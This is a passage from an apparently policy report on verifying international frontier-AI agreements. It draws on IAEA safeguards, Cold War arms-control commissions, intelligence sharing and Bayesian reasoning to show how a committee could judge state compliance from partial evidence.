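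Unfavourable findings are more credible than favourable ones. METR's criticism of Anthropic is believable partly because the company had no reason to want it published. A report with no criticism could mean that the company was safe, or that the auditor feared losing its access. Because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, an official in Beijing could see METR's conclusion but not check it. Anthropic said that the evidence could help other developers go faster.

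Auditors can also face political pressure. Asia Society reports that the White House forced out a new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the new executive order took effect. China still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models. In both countries, the people with authority tend not to be the ones who know how to test models.

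A closed state's audits are harder to believe because fewer people could contradict them. An American company that deceived its auditor could also be exposed by journalists, courts, rival firms or former employees. A Chinese company faces some of these risks, but the government can suppress most public disclosures. American secrecy laws, however, would protect a classified military programme in much the same way.

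One solution is for foreign inspectors to check the work of a country's own auditors. American law requires a public board to inspect the accountants of every company listed on an American stock exchange. For more than a decade China refused to let the board examine the records of accountants in China, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove Chinese companies from American exchanges if China kept refusing, and in August 2022 China agreed to allow inspections. American inspectors then examined audit files in Hong Kong.

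Inspectors learn less about a company from its auditor's files than from searching its offices, which probably made the arrangement easier to accept. The incentive was also strong, because Chinese companies wanted American investors. A similar scheme for AI could let foreign specialists check an auditor's methods and a random sample of its files in exchange for access to foreign chips or markets. It would not work for a military programme that never needed an outside auditor.

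Nuclear inspectors start from a state's own accounts but also take independent measurements, as they did with North Korea's plutonium. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly concludes that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace outside oversight.

### Steps towards verification, or a substitute for it

Supporters of modest measures argue that they make stronger ones easier to introduce later. Baker recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they wanted to. Harack and colleagues add that early research and policy can reduce the cost of later verification and the security concerns it raises. For instance, a state that already declares its data centres has an office that tracks how many chips it owns and officials who have debated definitions with foreign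 counterparts.

The measures in the Vienna Document began with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which governments agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops and made inviting observers voluntary. Eleven years later in Stockholm, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days and accepted inspections that a host could not refuse. Negotiators could build on existing practice, but the breakthrough came because Mikhail Gorbachev's government was willing to accept inspectors, a willingness that the earlier notices had not produced.

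Elsewhere, modest measures have not led to stronger ones. The Hague Code still has no verification after 24 years, and neither do the biological weapons declarations that began in the 1980s. Such arrangements can make stronger ones less likely, because a government can point to its yearly report when others ask for inspections. Politicians may also want a summit announcement for its own sake. The American-Chinese channel made headlines in September and November, but there is no public sign of a working line.

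A long delay would also be a problem for AI. Another eleven-year gap between voluntary notices and inspections would be eleven times as long as the initial response window in Gan's model. Governments that hope to expand a small agreement later would therefore need to write the expansion into it, for example by setting a date when notices become compulsory or a capability level that triggers joint testing.

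Measures are most likely to lead to verification if they cover facts that others can partly check and oblige the state to answer questions about them. A declaration of large data centres could do both. Published rules and exchanges of test methods may make AI safer, but a government could continue them for decades without having to explain a discrepancy. A duty to answer questions within 48 hours would be a modest first addition to the American-Chinese channel, since neither government would have to open a building to inspectors. A government that stayed silent would be breaking a rule, even if nobody yet knew what it was hiding.

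## How a committee can judge compliance from partial evidence

A duty to answer questions gives a committee more evidence, but the committee still has to decide what the answers, failures to answer and satellite images show together. One source will seldom be conclusive. The IAEA has the most experience of reaching formal judgements about states from such mixed evidence.

### How the IAEA evaluates a state

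About once a year, IAEA staff evaluate each state that has a safeguards agreement, which lets the agency check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes three streams of information that they use:

- reports from the state itself, such as lists of its nuclear material
- data that the agency collects, mostly through inspections
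- everything else, including news, scientific papers, satellite images and what other governments volunteer

Analysts compare the streams of information with one another. For example, a state might report importing 50 tonnes of uranium while the exporter reports selling it 60. According to IAEA training slides, staff ask whether the information is consistent, whether their picture of the nuclear programme is complete, and whether they have enough information to draw a conclusion.

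Much of the IAEA's work on open sources is routine. Software searches the web for nuclear keywords, adds new items to a database twice a day and tags each with a country and, where possible, a facility. Analysts then confirm or discard the items for their assigned countries, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. Krawec thinks researchers could soon build a public database of this kind for AI, since they would not need any government's consent. Krawec considers compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre much less feasible, because no international body has the power to demand them. The tools that are easiest to copy for AI are therefore the ones the IAEA uses to supplement its inspections.

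Iran's case shows how little satellite images can establish on their own. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) describes what the agency could still learn from commercial images after losing access to most Iranian sites. It could see damaged entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab, but it could not tell whether enrichment had stopped or what had become of the uranium.

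Older inspection data helped with some questions. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of Iran's most highly enriched uranium before the attacks, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records. But the agency had lost access in February 2021 to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Five years later, it could give no figure for how many centrifuges Iran had.

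Partial evidence can support a firm finding about the past. In June 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its Board that three undeclared sites had been part of a "structured" nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s (IAEA, 2025). Iran had given no credible explanation for uranium particles found at the sites and had tried to clean the sites up. The agency had the particles because Iran had once let inspectors in to collect them. A finished training run leaves no comparable residue in a building, so an AI committee would have more trouble reconstructing old violations.

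If a state refuses inspectors and monitoring devices, an AI committee has only the state's declarations and information from other sources, such as news reports. These may not be independent of each other. If a newspaper article about a data centre and the government's declaration both come from the same company announcement, their agreement is very weak evidence that the declaration is accurate.

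### From a refusal to a probability

A committee can make its reasoning explicit with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of a violation after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio works as it did for informants' reports. In the following example, all the numbers are invented.

Suppose the committee initially sees a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a state is running a forbidden training programme.

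1. The state refuses access. If 90 per cent of violators and 60 per cent of compliant states would refuse, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 9, or about 14 per cent.
2. Satellite images then reveal a data centre that the state did not declare. If this is five times as likely for a violator, the odds become 7.5 to 9, or about 45 per cent.

Now suppose inspections are so routine that only 10 per cent of compliant states would refuse. The likelihood ratio of a refusal is then 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the refusal alone raises the probability to 50 per cent. The undeclared site raises it further, to 83 per cent.

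The same refusal of external monitoring is much stronger evidence of non-compliance where states normally allow monitoring than where they don't. No government routinely admits foreign inspectors to its AI data centres today, so a refusal is weak evidence. Governments could make later refusals more informative by first making some harmless form of access common, such as a power meter that takes infrequent readings.

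The probability before the evidence also matters a great deal, and governments will disagree about it:

| Probability before the evidence | Refusal, where 60% of compliant states refuse | The same, plus an undeclared site | Refusal, where 10% of compliant states refuse | The same, plus an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 13% | 16% | 48% |
| 10% | 14% | 45% | 50% | 83% |
| 30% | 39% | 76% | 79% | 95% |

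An ally of the state might start with a 2 per cent estimate of the chance that it is violating the norms, and a rival with 30 per cent. If refusals are common, the same evidence raises the ally's estimate to 13 per cent and the rival's to 76, even if both reason correctly. The committee could avoid part of this disagreement by publishing its estimates of the likelihood ratios and letting each government apply them to its own starting point.

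The ratios are also guesses, because nobody has a record of past AI violators. If the undeclared site could be from two to ten times as likely for a violator as for a compliant state, the 45 per cent in the example becomes a range from 25 to 63 per cent. Publishing only the 45 per cent figure would overstate the precision of the committee's estimate.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each one takes into account the evidence already counted. The refusal and the undeclared site in the example may have the same innocent cause, since a secretive government tends to keep inspectors out and to leave military buildings off its lists.

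Suppose 50 per cent of violators have an undeclared site, whether or not they refuse access, compared with 10 per cent of compliant states, which gives the ratio of 5. But if 15 per cent of the compliant states that refuse access have one, the correct ratio after a refusal is 50/15, or about 3.3. The probability of a violation is then 36 per cent instead of 45.

Counting the same source more than once can cause much larger errors. Suppose three governments each tell the committee that the undeclared site is training a forbidden model, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the reports are independent, together they raise the probability from 45 to 96 per cent. If all three governments heard the story from one defector, the committee should count the reports as one, which raises the probability only to 71 per cent. Analysts made this kind of error over Iraq when they counted its evasiveness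 as evidence several times.

The same caution applies to searches that find nothing. Combining imperfect tools, as Harack and colleagues recommend, works only if the tools fail for different reasons. Photographs from two satellite companies will both miss a data centre inside a mountain, but sales records might reveal its chips.

A committee should ask where each report came from before giving it any weight. Governments may be unwilling to answer, but they might at least let the committee's staff check whether two reports share a source.

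### How to word a finding

The simplest finding a committee can make is that a state is compliant or not compliant. This works well for duties that anyone can see a state perform or neglect, such as answering a question by a deadline. It works badly for a hidden training programme, because the committee may think a violation is about as likely as not, and either finding would then be misleading.

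Graded wording is more accurate. American intelligence agencies, for instance, use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "roughly even chance" for 45 to 55. They state their confidence separately, because a 50 per cent estimate may come from strong evidence on both sides or from almost no evidence. This would be harder for a committee of governments than for a single agency, because the governments might bargain over the wording as they do over a communiqué.

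The committee can also report that it is unable to verify compliance. The IAEA routinely allows for this by matching its conclusions to its access. Its strongest conclusion is that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, according to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*. Only states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, can receive it. This "broader conclusion" requires high confidence that the state's declarations are correct and complete, according to a paper published by NTI. A state without the protocol can at best receive a conclusion about the material it declared, and the agency draws no conclusion about a state without a safeguards agreement.

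Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had both agreements in force that year. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of them and only the narrower one for 61. The agency may not have finished looking for undeclared activities in a state, so the narrower conclusion is not an accusation. A state can also lose the broader conclusion, and the IAEA's *Report by the Director General on Safeguards Implementation for 2019* (2020) mentions one state for which the agency could no longer draw it.

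An AI committee could use a similar scale:

| What the state allows | Most favourable finding it could receive |
|---|---|
| No declarations and no access | No conclusion |
| Declarations only | Outside evidence does not contradict the declarations |
| Declarations, with visits or devices at declared sites | The declared chips did the declared work, within a stated margin |
| All of this, plus visits to suspected undeclared sites | No sign of a forbidden training run anywhere in the country |

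Such a scale would give honest governments a modest reason to allow outside scrutiny, because only states that allowed it could earn the better findings. It would also stop a state that refused scrutiny from presenting the lack of evidence against it as proof of compliance.

If a proven violation brought penalties and a finding of "unable to verify" brought none, violators would refuse access indefinitely. A treaty could reduce the incentive to refuse by setting a time limit, for example by suspending some benefits after two years without a conclusion.

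In its June 2025 resolution on Iran, the IAEA's Board declared non-compliance and added that the agency was "not able to verify" that no nuclear material had been diverted. An AI committee could likewise combine two kinds of finding. If a state refused to explain why suppliers had sent it more chips than it declared, the committee could find that the state had breached its duty to explain, and estimate how likely it was to have breached the training cap. Under a closed agreement with no duty to explain, the committee could only give the estimate and say that it was unable to verify compliance with the cap.

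### Members, votes and vetoes

IAEA staff evaluate the evidence, but a Board of 35 governments decides whether to find a state in non-compliance. The United States divided the work similarly in the 1970s. Sidney Graybeal, the former American commissioner for arms-control complaints, told the Senate in 1979 that intelligence agencies reported what the Soviet Union was doing and policy officials decided whether it was a violation.

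This division makes sense because a violation depends on the agreement's wording as well as the facts. Satellite analysts could measure the Soviet SS-19 missile but could not decide what the negotiators had meant by "heavy". But governments can misrepresent the facts to suit their alliances. If the committee's experts had to publish their assessment before the vote, other countries could at least see where the governments had departed from it.

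The voting rule can decide the outcome by itself. In September 2026 the IAEA Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The resolution needed only a majority of those voting for or against. Any one of the three opponents, Russia, China and Niger, could have blocked it if the Board had required consensus, and it would have fallen one vote short if the Board had required two-thirds of all 35 members.

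The United States and China would probably each want a veto before joining an AI committee, and neither would let the committee condemn it. A veto over penalties would do less damage than a veto over factual findings, because the committee's experts could still publish an unwelcome assessment of either country even if the governments could not agree on a response. The accused state should be able to reply in full but not to vote on its own case.

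A committee's membership also affects its credibility. A committee of close American allies would have good access to chip records but little influence in Beijing. One that included the main supplier states, both leading AI powers and several countries without a frontier industry would be slower, but its findings would be harder to dismiss as a rival's accusation. Even a mixed membership will not satisfy every accused state. Iran called the September resolution political, although countries from several regions sit on the Board.

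### Private clarification

Governments often prefer to ask about a suspicious activity privately before anyone votes on it. The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission for this purpose. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972), each country appointed a commissioner and a deputy. The commission was to meet at least twice a year, normally in Geneva, and either commissioner could call an extra session.

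The commission had no neutral members and could not rule against anyone. Its tasks included discussing "situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could ask a question without alleging a violation. By September 1979 it had completed 15 sessions. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the United States had raised eight compliance issues and the Soviet Union at least five.

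Graybeal considered only one of the Soviet complaints legitimate. During construction work, American crews had put shelters over Minuteman missile silos that blocked the view from satellites. In 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by about half, which gave Soviet satellites a better view without the United States having to admit a violation.

The commission's rules kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Graybeal explained that either government could still go public on its own if it thought its interests required it. His successor, Robert Buchheim, said the privacy made the exchanges unusually candid. Privacy also let the two sides discuss an ambiguous photograph without outsiders concluding that the treaty was collapsing. Graybeal knew of no case in which protecting intelligence sources had stopped the United States from raising an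 issue. He advised raising each issue promptly and settling it separately from other disputes.

Both men were defending a body they had helped to run, but others also thought it useful. *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a 1986 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, credits the commission with settling questions about both countries to their mutual satisfaction. But President Ronald Reagan complained, in a statement quoted in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, that another year of intensive exchanges had not led Moscow to correct its violations. The Krasnoyarsk radar was among the disputes the commission failed to resolve. The commission could clear up misunderstandings when both governments wanted the treaties to survive, but it could not make either give up something it wanted to keep.

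Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations can weaken a rule, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. If a committee announced five suspected secret training runs in a year, some governments might conclude that it would be foolish to keep complying.

A multilateral committee could begin with a private stage involving its technical staff, the accused state and the government that raised the question. This stage would need a deadline, because the American question about extra Soviet silos stayed open for almost four years, far longer than any response window in Gan's model. After perhaps 60 days, the committee could tell all its members whether the accused state's answer had resolved the question, without publishing the technical details.

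### Why governments withhold what they know

Without inspectors, a committee depends heavily on national intelligence agencies, which may prefer to withhold what they know. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this the disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*. A government that reveals evidence of a violation helps expose the violator but may also reveal how it got the evidence. The violator can then change its telephones, move its equipment or arrest the informant.

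In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but did not publish them, although officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act. In 1962 it had published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, with great diplomatic success, but a CIA memorandum the following March complained that the Soviets now "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

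Commercial secrecy can also make a refusal to share evidence hard to judge. In a trade dispute with the European Union, South Korea refused to reveal its shipbuilders' costs, arguing that competitors would benefit. Outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting real secrets or hiding evidence against itself. A chipmaker might refuse to share its customer list for the same reason, and a committee would have the same difficulty judging the refusal.

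Governments can try to avoid the dilemma by sharing only their conclusions, but Carnegie and Carson see two problems with this. Recipients cannot check the claim or use its details to investigate further. They may also reasonably suspect manipulation, because they know that the government making the claim usually has a stake in the outcome.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) proposes that governments show sensitive evidence to a few officials at an international body, who check it and publish only their conclusion. The body must handle secrets securely and have a reputation for impartiality. Carnegie and Carson found that governments shared more intelligence about suspected nuclear violations after the IAEA improved its protection of secrets.

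Each government still chooses what to put in the vault, so the committee's findings can be biased even if every document is genuine. If the United States supplied most of the intelligence, the committee might learn a lot about American rivals and nothing about American allies.

A vault would also be less secure for AI than for many other subjects. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for cyber-espionage to get into some of its systems. The organisation could tolerate this because the systems still kept everyone else out. For an AI committee, those few states would probably include the ones whose compliance mattered most. An American agency would hesitate to deposit evidence about China where Chinese hackers might read it, and China would have the same worry about American hackers. In-person briefings and paper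 files in a safe would help but would slow the work.

Somebody also has to handle complaints when secrets leak. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a separate commission for disputes about confidentiality. OPCW members revised the commission's rules in *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022).

The committee must also test the evidence it receives. In 2012 the Associated Press published a leaked graph that supposedly came from Iranian research on nuclear explosions, and physicists soon pointed out errors in it. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2012) warned that the IAEA would lose credibility if it did not examine such material rigorously, since the agency relied more and more on information from others.

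Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers this kind of intelligence sharing risky but essential. Intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of a secret programme, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to enter a site and confirm or disprove them. If a state refused inspectors, the committee would be left with an accusation that it could not check on site and might not be able to show to the accused. It would be fairer, and probably more persuasive, never to find a violation solely on evidence that the accused state had no chance to answer.

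### Commercial images as a partial answer

Commercial satellite images avoid much of this difficulty because the committee can buy and publish them itself. When the IAEA asked in February 2026 to inspect the tunnels at Isfahan, it cited such images of the traffic there. Iran refused, but the agency could publicly explain its request without relying on anyone's secret intelligence.

If an informant secretly names a site, a committee can also buy commercial satellite images of it and ask the government about any cooling towers they show, without mentioning the informant. The government may still wonder why the committee picked that site. Buying images of many sites on a regular schedule would make the choice less revealing.

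Companies that sell satellite images are not fully independent of governments. From 1997, for example, US law barred American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those available from foreign firms. A committee should buy images from companies in several countries. It should also keep its own archive, so that it still has old images if a government presses a company to withdraw them.

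Images can support a finding that a state left a large data centre off its declaration. But to judge compliance with a rule about what the chips compute, the committee would still need secret information or the state's consent.

### What can follow a finding

The evidence required should depend on the step the committee is considering. Let F be the harm of taking that step against an innocent state and M the harm of failing to take it against a guilty one. If the probability of a violation is p, the step is worthwhile when

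p > F / (F + M)

A request for clarification does little harm to an innocent state. If failing to question a guilty state would do 19 times as much harm as questioning an innocent one, the committee should ask whenever the probability of a violation is above 5 per cent. If wrongly cutting off a state's chip supply would be as harmful as wrongly leaving it in place, the threshold for a cut-off is 50 per cent. In the first example, the 14 per cent probability given the refusal would justify a question, but even the 45 per cent probability given the undeclared site would fall just short of justifying a cut-off. Nobody can measure these harms, F and M, precisely, but governments could agree in advance which steps need stronger evidence.

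If a state's answer is unsatisfactory, the committee could recommend withdrawing shared benefits. The IAEA's Board can suspend technical assistance and ask for the return of equipment supplied through the agency. In 2021, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office. The penalty was mild because Syria gained little from those rights. An AI agreement would need benefits that states would not want to lose, such as rented computing power in other member states.

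For a country that imports its chips, limits on supplies would hurt more. Exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment could stop sales without the committee's permission, but its finding would help them act together. South Korea might be more willing to give up sales in response to a multilateral finding than an American request.

Finally, the committee could refer the case to the UN Security Council. Russia and China supported referring Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions on the country that December. They opposed the September 2026 referral, and both can veto any action in the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the new referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Ten weeks later Iran still had not let inspectors into the bombed sites, and the United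 States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

A critical finding can make cooperation harder. Israel attacked Iran the day after the IAEA Board's resolution of June 2025. It had been preparing the attack long before, but other governments may conclude from the timing that a critical finding can help an enemy justify a war. Iran responded to the Board's November resolution by cancelling the Cairo agreement on inspections. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the IAEA has since proposed "incremental steps" towards renewed inspections, which might be easier for Iran to accept than full access at once.

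A committee without powers could still help the parties to an AI agreement decide how long to keep holding back their own programmes, which they do on the assumption that everyone else is doing the same. If the committee reported early that it could no longer verify a rival's restraint, they could demand better evidence or prepare a response while there was still time. Without the committee, each government would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, and those with weak agencies would have to take an ally's word. Critics can reasonably object that the committee would not change the accused state's behaviour. This objection is strongest for the United States and China, which could block penalties and would suffer least from supply limits.
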